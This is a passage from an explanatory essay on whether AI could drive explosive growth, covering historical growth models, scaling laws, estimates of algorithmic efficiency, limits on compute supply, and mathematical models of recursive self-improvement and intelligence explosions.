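| 1850–1950 | 1.2 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.74% |
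| 1950–1998 | 2.5 billion | 6 billion | 1.8% |

Growth clearly rises with population, and Kremer calculated that the two were roughly proportional until 1950. But there are large exceptions, such as the first millennium AD, when population was larger than in the previous thousand years but grew about a third as fast.

Kremer's other test compared societies that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the connected continents of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, where the population had died out. This order matches the sizes of their starting populations. But the test has only five cases, and the larger places also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

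Population may also explain less than the simple model suggests. Charles Jones's *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999) simulates an economy in which the yearly number of new ideas rises 110,000-fold between 25,000 BC and the twentieth century. Population growth accounts for a factor of 108, and property rights that better reward inventors account for a factor of 245.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fitted about two million years of world output with three modes of exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. Output doubled about every 224,000 years in the first and every 909 years in the second, and he estimated that it would double every 6.3 years in a fully industrial economy. Each mode is more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Hanson took this as weak evidence that a new mode might appear within a century, with output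 doubling in days or weeks. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, doubling in about 23 years, so it hasn't yet reached his industrial rate.

Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, returned to continuous acceleration. It modelled gross world product since 10,000 BC as a path with random shocks, in which the expected growth rate depends on the size of the economy. The shocks produce a range of possible futures, and in nearly all of them gross world product reaches infinity, in a median year of 2047. A newly posted version, Roodman (2026), gives the same date. The historical fit looks good, since most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what the model would have forecast.

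Roodman points out that natural resources would run out before output became infinite, and that adding them to the model can turn explosive growth into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than it has seemed over the last two centuries.

It's hard to choose between Hanson's account, in which growth comes in distinct modes, and Roodman's, in which it accelerates continuously. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* says the fast growth of the last 200 years could come from either. If growth accelerates continuously, the next speed-up should already be showing in the data. If it comes in modes, there might be no warning, and three modes are too few to predict a fourth.

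The problem is worse because the early figures for world output are estimates. Hanson explains that DeLong found a linear relation between income per person and population growth from 1850 to 1950, and used it to estimate ancient incomes from ancient population estimates. The data Hanson fitted therefore have a link between population growth and income built in. The population estimates are also uncertain. DeLong warns that agreement among the sources doesn't make them correct, and one estimate for 5000 BC is about eight times as high as the rest. A close fit to these data is therefore weak evidence for any particular curve.

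The most recent data are the best, and they don't show acceleration. World population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes economic growth as roughly constant since 1900. Roodman acknowledges that his model doesn't fit the stable growth of recent decades well. But Open Philanthropy's plain-language account of his work says that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that nobody can be sure this one won't.

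The loop in Kremer's mechanism broke because people began to have fewer children as they became richer, so extra output no longer produced extra people. The mechanism can therefore be right about the past and still predict no further acceleration. For the loop to restart, output would have to produce researchers in some other way.

### What electricity and computers changed

Earlier general-purpose technologies took a long time to affect productivity. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) compared the slow gains from computers with those from electricity. Power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric lighting had reached only about 3% of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Neither figure passed half until the 1920s.

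The design of factories explains much of this delay. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. The machines had to stand close to the shafts, so owners stacked them on several floors. Early adopters often replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the rest, which saved little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this meant building a new factory, and few owners would scrap one that still worked.

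Annual productivity growth in American manufacturing was about 5 percentage points higher in the 1920s than in the previous decade, and David found that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for about half of the increase. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, call manufacturing the main source of the rise in productivity across the private economy.

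US income per person has grown by close to 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, and this long-run trend didn't rise with electrification, the car or the computer. Computers seem to have helped productivity growth from about 1995 to 2004, but it then slowed again. On a logarithmic chart of income covering 150 years, a reader couldn't pick out the arrival of any of these technologies.

A steady growth rate could mean that even the most important inventions don't change it, so AI probably won't either. It could also mean that growth would have slowed without them. The second reading fits better with Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity was falling the whole time, since something had to make up for the decline.

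Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, support the second reading. In their accounts of key US sectors, the productivity of capital has grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than the productivity of labour and general improvements combined. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. They warn that the numbers in their draft will change. If the numbers are roughly right, the steady 2% growth already includes a great deal of automation, and further automation might only sustain that rate.

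In Philippon's data, the yearly increments increased around 1930, just as factories finished switching to electric motors, so electricity may have changed the trend after all. He finds no comparable break for computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that AI will spread as electricity did and that its economic effects will take decades. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the products built on those methods and from the adoption of those products. Even after a better model is released, firms have to reorganise work around it and, in areas such as medicine, show that it is safe. A survey they cite found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey is now two years old and can't show how fast use is growing, but the gap between trying a tool and rebuilding work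 around it is what David's account would predict.

This is a strong argument about the economy. Whether it also applies to AI capability depends on whether developers need experience from hospitals, courts and factories to make their systems more capable. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises this question in its subtitle, "What if AGI Can't Be Developed in an Ivory Tower?" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) If developers do need that experience, slow adoption will slow the research too. If they can make most of their progress through coding and experiments inside their own companies, they can use each new model as soon as they finish training it, without waiting for anyone else to rebuild a factory.

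### Testing for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looks for signs that growth is about to take off. He defines a singularity as a point after which rapid improvements in computing and AI sharply raise economic growth. In his model, whether this happens depends on how easily information technology can substitute for other inputs. If it substitutes well, cheap computing can take over more and more of production. Otherwise, the economy still needs the other inputs, and the slower-growing input limits growth.

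The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. With σ above 1, a growing input receives a growing share of income. In the usual formula,

capital's share / labour's share = c·(K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

where K is capital adjusted for its efficiency, L is labour and c is a constant. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical simulation by Nordhaus, in which labour is constant, σ is 1.25 and the efficiency of capital improves by 10% a year. The exponent is then 0.2, so a tenfold increase in effective capital per worker raises the ratio of the shares by only 58%. Moving capital from a third of income to 90% would take an increase in K/L of almost 2 million-fold. Efficiency gains alone would need about 150 years for that, though investment would shorten the wait. Growth accelerates in this model, but for a long time it does so too slowly for anyone to notice.

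Nordhaus drew up six tests of whether the economy is on such a path. If it were, for example, productivity growth should already be rising and capital's share of income should be heading towards 100%. According to Overcoming Bias, four of the six trends were going in the opposite direction to the one predicted, including productivity growth, which was slowing. *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises his conclusion as no singularity before 2100. The journal version, Nordhaus (2021), appeared before ChatGPT and the investment boom that followed, so his data can't show whether those trends have since reversed.

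Nordhaus's tests also have a limitation that new data wouldn't remove. They test whether computers are replacing workers in general, whereas the argument for compounding AI progress is about replacing researchers in particular. As Overcoming Bias points out, growth in the simulation accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. The machines take over production but don't speed up the invention of better machines.

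The main objection to extrapolating from the historical record is that people still had to do the research throughout it, as they did with the single technologies. Open Philanthropy's report finds that standard growth models, including those that economists designed to explain the steady growth of the twentieth century, typically predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very effectively for labour. Higher output would then fund more computers, which would do more research and restore the feedback in Kremer's loop. The last century's steady growth wouldn't be evidence against this, because no technology in that century could do a researcher's whole job.

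The reply is weaker for AI that automates only part of research. Computers took over almost all scientific calculation, once done by people, and the growth rate did not change. Chip designers have used design software for decades, yet the field still needed 18 times as many researchers. Past experience with partly automated research is therefore fairly discouraging, and there is no past experience with fully automated research. Even if an AI company had already automated its research, Nordhaus's tests would detect it only after the results had turned into products, investment and income.

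## How much capability added computing power and better algorithms buy

Researchers can already measure how much capability developers gain from extra computing power and how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power they need. Both would affect how fast AI improved if it did its own research.

### Running a scaling experiment

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its error, called the loss, is lower when the model gave a higher probability to the word that came next. A scaling law relates the loss to training compute, which researchers count in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations.

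Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a family of models with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They kept the proportions of the design the same and adjusted the training settings to suit each size. A model that is too small for its compute budget soon stops improving, and one that is too large runs out of compute before it has seen enough text. They therefore kept only the best results at each level of compute and fitted one curve through them:

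L = E + a·C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is compute and a is a constant. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because no model can predict text perfectly. The rest of the loss is reducible. It falls as compute grows, and the exponent α determines how fast.

Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, where α is a measured exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 "Chinchilla" study gave a widely used value of 0.154, so each halving takes about 90 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093, which raises the factor to about 1,700. The two groups used different text and split it into tokens differently, so neither exponent applies to AI in general. If compute grows fivefold a year, a halving takes 2.8 years with the first exponent and 4.6 years with the second.

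The table uses the Chinchilla exponent and starts the reducible loss at 1.

| Compute | Reducible loss | Reduction from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used a scaling law to advise developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models rather than more text. The Chinchilla study, by Hoffmann and colleagues, corrected that law and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow equally. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the first study. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction gave developers who had followed the old advice a 3.7-fold saving in compute by 2023. The mistake is a reason for caution about all scaling laws, since their main use is to predict the results of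 large training runs from small ones.

### Small drops in error and large gains in usefulness

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Measured by loss, the returns are worse than logarithmic. Logarithmic returns would reduce the loss by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute, but the reductions in the table shrink from 0.30 to 0.10. Ord has also argued from the early scaling laws that accuracy improves very slowly as resources increase.

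The usual reply is that users care about whether a system finishes their tasks, not about its loss. A modest gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase the share of tasks it finishes. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish 12% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 82%.

Benchmark results give this reply some support. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared models within three generations of Llama, Meta's family of language models. The models in each generation differed in size but shared the same algorithms and data. Their capability scores rose by roughly the same amount each time compute was multiplied by a given factor, even though under a scaling law each such increase reduces the loss by less than the one before.

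The same study fitted a formula that converts its capability scores into METR's time horizon, the length of task a system completes half the time. Together, the two fits imply that the time horizon grows as compute to the power 0.62, so ten times the compute gives a time horizon about four times as long. That is slower than proportional growth but much faster than logarithmic growth. The estimate is rough because results for the three Llama generations range from 2.8 to 5.5 times, and the two fits come from different sets of models.

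A score based on existing tests may also miss the most valuable gains. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) looks back at a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do. The table doesn't mention question answering, programming or mathematics, all of which became possible through scaling and better algorithms. A forecaster who predicted only AI's progress on the tasks in the table would have missed most of what happened next.

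High scores don't guarantee usefulness. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 trial in which Epoch gave six models some of its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of employees, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index. The argument about diminishing returns therefore depends on which output one cares about, and nobody has a curve for real work comparable to the one for loss.

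### From compute to the capabilities index

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the returns to compute in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across models with different amounts of training compute, the ECI was about 4.5 points higher for each doubling of compute and 15 points higher for each tenfold increase, based on an estimate of about 6.5 points per factor of e (2.72).

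This figure probably includes some gains that didn't come from compute. Models trained with more compute are usually newer, so they also tend to have better algorithms and data. The comparison within Llama generations avoids this problem and gives a slope of only about 4 ECI points in the same units. A developer who trained a larger version of an existing model might therefore gain about 60% of what the 6.5-point figure suggests. But the smaller slope is based on only twelve models from one company.

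### Reinforcement learning and inference

Since late 2024, developers have also improved models by using compute in two other ways. The first is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The second is letting the finished model work through a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, during inference (when someone is using it). Developers call models built this way reasoning models.

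Outsiders know much less about how these methods scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe the scaling laws for reinforcement learning as largely unpublished. One exception is a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites it as evidence that better reinforcement-learning algorithms change the slope of the training curve. If so, the value of a better algorithm depends on how much compute a developer uses with it.

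Ho and Berg (2025), whose estimate Epoch AI also cites, estimated that the first reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics benchmarks about as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would. If multiplying compute by e adds 6.5 ECI points, a tenfold increase adds about 15, or about a year of progress at the recent rate. But the reasoning models cost considerably more to run.

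Cunningham and colleagues use a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson to estimate how far extra inference compute can substitute for a better model. They estimate that one ECI point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more inference compute, so ten times the compute would be worth about 8 to 15 points. They warn that the estimate is out of date and combines results from different tasks and model generations. If the estimate is roughly right, the returns to inference compute are logarithmic too. A developer also pays for training only once, while longer reasoning adds to the cost every time the model runs.

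Inference capacity still has room to grow faster than the supply of chips. In a November 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If it grows threefold a year, developers need a third as much compute each year for the same result. Threefold is also the best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Cunningham and colleagues cite it alongside estimates of 3.5-fold, by Whitfill and colleagues, and tenfold, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. The full range is wider still. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts the rate at about 1.6-fold, while MIRI's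 *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) arrives at 16- to 60-fold. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit.)

These estimates measure different things. The threefold figure covers pre-training, the initial stage of learning from text, and uses models from 2012 to 2023. Ho's tenfold figure includes later stages such as reinforcement learning. It is an informal best guess, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Gundlach's 1.6-fold figure holds data and model size fixed, so it leaves out much of what developers have improved. Ho thinks most of the measured progress comes from better data, so "algorithmic" may be the wrong word for it.

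MIRI's figure is high partly because it tracks the models that reach an existing level of capability with the least compute so far. Developers can often reach that level with little compute by training a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But this method requires the larger model to exist already, so the savings are weak evidence of how quickly the best models improve.

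The estimates are also based on little data. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and, by Epoch AI's estimate, about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, efficiency would grow by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. That is implausible, but the standard method of drawing a line through a few models can produce such results.

More careful statistics don't remove the problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that capability equals k·ln(F) + b, where F is training compute in FLOP and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with less compute by a factor of

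exp(Δb / k)

The central values, Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, give about sixfold progress a year. Small changes in k have large effects because it is in the exponent's denominator. The Llama 2 value, k = 0.20, gives fourfold progress, while the Llama 3.1 value, k = 0.12, gives twentyfold. A lower k means that added compute improves capability less, so the formula attributes more of the same progress to algorithms.

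### Gains that depend on scale

All these yearly rates assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute for everyone. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced, the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target for the loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

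This happens when the two designs have different exponents. Suppose the old design has the exponent α₁ and the new one has a larger exponent α₂. If both have the same irreducible loss, then matching a new model trained with compute C takes an amount of compute proportional to C^(α₂/α₁) with the old design. The saving is therefore proportional to

C^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

which keeps growing as developers add compute, even if nobody invents anything.

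Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute budgets of 2023 and calculated that pre-training had become 3,360 times as efficient since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards, the gain over the same period was only about 20-fold. They attributed 88% of the larger gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction, both of which help more at larger scales.

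The rate of progress also depends on the baseline. In Gundlach and colleagues' example, a series of ever larger models that use a recent improvement called mixture of experts becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary Transformers, the same series is always twice as efficient, so its yearly gain is zero. If developers stopped adding compute, the yearly gain relative to LSTMs would also fall to zero.

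If much of the progress that forecasters attribute to research came from buying more chips, a self-improving AI system that did brilliant research on a fixed supply of compute might improve much less than the historical trend suggests.

The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extend a curve by about five powers of ten. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also looked for changes in the exponents and found them negligible, although it inferred this from past models rather than running experiments. Epoch AI adds that capabilities rose in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale.

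Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that cause and effect may run the other way. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that work well at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that don't need more of it, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

### Splitting up a year's progress

The slope and the growth rates together give a rough account of where progress comes from. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a gain in either has the same effect on capability, then

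ECI points per year = s·ln(growth in compute) + s·ln(growth in efficiency)

where s is the number of points for each multiplication by e.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. With s = 6.5, this growth adds 10.5 points a year, and threefold growth in efficiency adds another 7.1. The total of 17.6 is somewhat above the observed rate of 14 to 16 points. The table shows other combinations and the total if compute grew only twofold.

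| Points per multiplication by e | Efficiency growth per year | Points from compute (5x) | Points from efficiency | Total | Total if compute grows 2x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 2.1x | 10.5 | 4.8 | 15.3 | 9.3 |
| 6.5 | 3x | 10.5 | 7.1 | 17.6 | 11.6 |
| 6.5 | 10x | 10.5 | 15.0 | 25.4 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 3x | 6.4 | 4.4 | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 6x | 6.4 | 7.2 | 13.6 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 10x | 6.4 | 9.2 | 15.6 | 12.0 |

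Three rows come close to the observed rate of progress. Compute accounts for about two thirds of progress in the first of these rows and about two fifths in the last, so we can't tell from the observed rate alone how much algorithms contribute. The rate does make some combinations unlikely, such as a slope of 6.5 with tenfold growth in efficiency, which probably counts the same gains twice.

The calculation fits models without reasoning less well. Epoch AI finds that they improved by only 6 points a year, but fivefold growth in compute should have added at least that much even without better algorithms. Either the slopes are too high or training compute improves capability less consistently than the formula assumes. In any case, the later rise to 14 points a year probably came more from reasoning than from larger training runs.

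If compute growth slowed from fivefold to twofold, the three rows that fit would lose between 23% and 39% of their yearly progress. The loss would be greater if efficiency depends on scale. In the extreme case, where efficiency grows only because compute does, both terms would shrink by 57%, and the first row would fall from 15.3 points to 6.6. A chip shortage could also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10%.

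### What could slow the growth of compute

The fivefold annual growth in training compute comes mostly from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training the largest models rises 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold growth, close to the measured rate. If budgets stopped growing, cheaper chips alone would add only about 2.6 ECI points a year, even at the higher slope.

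According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, or about $40 billion a year, and this spending is growing fourfold annually. Three more years at that rate would bring it to about $2.6 trillion a year. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold annually. Investors may pay for several more rounds if revenue keeps up, but spending growth has to slow long before most physical limits matter.

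The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, compared with about sixfold in 2023. Leading developers can increase their computing power faster than the total supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Starting from 12.5%, a company whose compute grew fivefold a year while the world's grew 2.6-fold would need the world's entire supply after a little over three years. Supply can also jump. The computing power of Google's AI chip shipments, which Broadcom supplies, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, though that is only one quarter's growth.

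Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. Developers can't extend runs indefinitely, because a model that takes too long to train is out of date by the time it is ready. If run times stop increasing, growth in training compute could slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

Power and construction limit how fast developers can add computing power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but that very large sites usually take one to three years. Epoch AI's November 2026 figure for sites that draw a gigawatt, roughly as much power as a million American homes, is about two years. The largest known site, Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach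 3.7 million by January 2028, so the largest site's computing power would grow only a little more than twofold a year. Developers could still train one model across several sites.

Local opposition adds to the delays. Developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after residents objected, according to a count by *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Epoch AI still expects the growth in training compute to continue through 2030. But chip supply is growing much more slowly than training compute, so growth of between twofold and fivefold seems more likely later in that period.

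## Models of when AI progress would compound

### The step missing from Good's argument

The argument that AI could compound its own progress dates from the 1960s. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" and called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

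The argument leaves out how large each improvement is and how long it takes. If each gain in ability is half the size of the last, so that successive machines score 100, 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, then every machine designs a better one but none reaches 120. An explosion also requires better machines to speed up improvement by more than its growing difficulty slows it down.

Many feedback loops fail this test. The forum post *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out that teachers train the next generation of teachers without a runaway rise in teaching quality. Its main example is a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets and invests $5 million in a process that is 3% more efficient. The company saves $300,000 a year and needs more than 16 years to recover its investment, so it has little to spend on a second round of research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence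 explosion?* (2026) notes that computer chips are in a loop too, because better chips run better chip-design tools. AI wouldn't be the first technology to help improve itself, so the argument depends on how strong its feedback is.

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply the missing step in Good's argument. He proposed that a more intelligent designer is always better at designing intelligent systems, and by a proportionate amount. His evidence was that Alan Turing, with only fairly small advantages in ability over an average person, designed a computer, while the average person would design nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the relation would hold through many rounds of self-improvement.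 He also doubts that the difference in design ability was small, given what Turing did with it. Both criticisms seem right, so Good's argument still lacks its most important premise.

### An equation for the feedback

Researchers usually model the feedback with a differential equation:

dA/dt = k·A^r

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is the level of capability or efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. The constant k sets the initial speed. The exponent r determines how much a higher level speeds up further progress, since doubling A multiplies the rate by 2^r. If r is 1, the rate doubles too, and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the rate less than doubles, and percentage growth falls as A rises. If r is above 1, percentage growth rises with A, and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called singular growth.

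The table starts each case at A = 1 with k = 0.5 a year.

| Year | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 2.49 | 2.72 | 3.05 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 32 |
| 8 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 9 | 24.8 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After one year, the highest value is only about 5% above the lowest. No measure of AI capability is accurate enough to tell these cases apart, even though one of them ends in a mathematical singularity nine years later. They diverge because their doubling times change differently. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. Each doubling takes 15% longer than the last when r = 0.8, but even this weak feedback produces a 32-fold rise in ten years.

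Even a perfect measurement of r today wouldn't show whether an intelligence explosion will occur, because r could change as A rises. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that singular growth depends on the whole path from the current level upwards. Faster growth over one stretch can make up for slower growth over another. Measurements over a limited range are therefore evidence for or against an explosion, but they can't confirm it or rule it out unless we already know the form of the equation.

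### Where the exponent comes from

The equation is more useful if r has a meaning that researchers can investigate. Most recent models take it from work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995. The simplest assumption about research is that each researcher raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage a year:

dA/dt = δ·L·A

L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. Jones made two corrections to this. Twice as many researchers working at the same time produce less than twice as much, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. He therefore replaced L with L^λ, where λ is at most 1. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect. Researchers also tend to find the easier ideas first, which he represented by multiplying the right-hand side by A^(−β), with β above zero. This is the fishing-out effect. The result is

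dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, r is 1 − β, which is below 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially. If the number of researchers, L, grows exponentially at a rate n, technology, A, settles into exponential growth at the rate λn/β. Bloom and colleagues found this pattern, in which steady progress needed ever more researchers.

Now let AI systems do all the research, and let A stand for their computational efficiency, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run on a given stock of chips. If C is the amount of compute, the supply of AI labour is

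L = C·A

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this is the equation from the table, with

r = 1 + λ − β

Growth is therefore singular whenever λ is greater than β. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies research output by 2^λ. It also uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the percentage progress a given team can make by 2^β. With λ = 0.7, for example, twice as many researchers do 62% more research. If β is 0.5, each doubling cuts a team's percentage progress by 29%, the extra research more than makes up for the loss, and r is 1.2. If β is 0.9, the cut is 46%, which outweighs the extra research, and r is 0.8.

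Those values are invented, and β varies far more between real fields. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a β of about 0.2 for the density of computer chips and about 3 for the productivity of the whole US economy.

The formula also suggests a way to use historical data to estimate the strength of the feedback. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that in the conventional model, the loop explodes if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs behind it. This follows from Jones's growth rate, since λn/β is greater than n exactly when λ is greater than β. Forecasters can therefore compare the two growth rates instead of measuring λ and β separately, as long as the past relation holds after AI takes over the research.

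Efficiency may not be the right thing to model. Ord points out that a rise in efficiency produces more AI labour of the same quality, so the equation describes a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also spend their time making AI more intelligent.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that the model overestimates what adding more labour of the same quality can achieve. If enough labour can always substitute for better labour, then some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of the papers on OpenAI's first GPT models, which is hard to believe. The paper's own model therefore separates efficiency from capability, which it defines as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform. The standard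 equation leaves out improvements in the quality of researchers and probably overstates what more of them can do, so both criticisms can be correct.

### Linked feedback loops

Better software is only one way for AI to improve AI. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes two others in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). AI could design better chips, or AI and robots could build more chip factories. These three feedback loops run at very different speeds. Forethought estimated that training a leading model took about three months. Getting a new chip technology into factories and making a useful stock of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. Forethought expects AI companies to automate their software work first, because it is entirely virtual and they have direct access to it.

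A feedback loop that is too weak to cause explosive growth alone can still do so together with others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network of sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. It also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

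As a made-up example, suppose each doubling of software efficiency leads to another 0.8 of a doubling in software and 0.3 of a doubling in chip performance. Each doubling of chip performance, in turn, leads to another 0.8 of a doubling in chips and 0.3 in software. Progress in either sector alone would die out, because one doubling would lead to gains of 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and so on, or four further doublings in total. But the links between the sectors make growth explosive. If both begin with one doubling, each gains 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 doublings in the next round, then 1.21, then 1.33.

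In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, growth reaches a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes that AI fully automates software research and automates 5% of research in the other sectors. The 5% is modest, but sceptics doubt the full automation of software research. The result is best read as a claim about what would follow from full automation, not as evidence that it is near.

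*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies. It divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which progress gets harder. The resulting ratio is like the number epidemiologists use to describe whether an outbreak is growing. When it is below 1, the effect of an improvement weakens from one development cycle to the next. If companies share their improvements, the industry can be above 1 even when no single company is. Crossing this threshold needn't coincide with any particular level of AI capability, and rising research difficulty can later end the self-amplification.

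### How long each round takes

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, so each small gain immediately speeds up the next. In practice, developers must design, train and deploy a model before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and shows that accounting for it changes the conclusions.

The table below shows the effect for the r = 1.2 case from the earlier table. The right-hand column uses the same rule, but A improves only once a year, by 0.5·A^1.2.

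| Year | Continuous improvement | One improvement a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.69 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 32 | 10.4 |
| 9 | 100,000 | 157 |
| 10 | infinite | 372 |

Growth in the right-hand column still accelerates, from 50% in the first year to 137% in the tenth. But it never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. The same holds for any r, as long as generation time has a minimum. When each round takes time, strong feedback normally produces super-exponential growth without a singularity, which is a narrow special case in continuous models.

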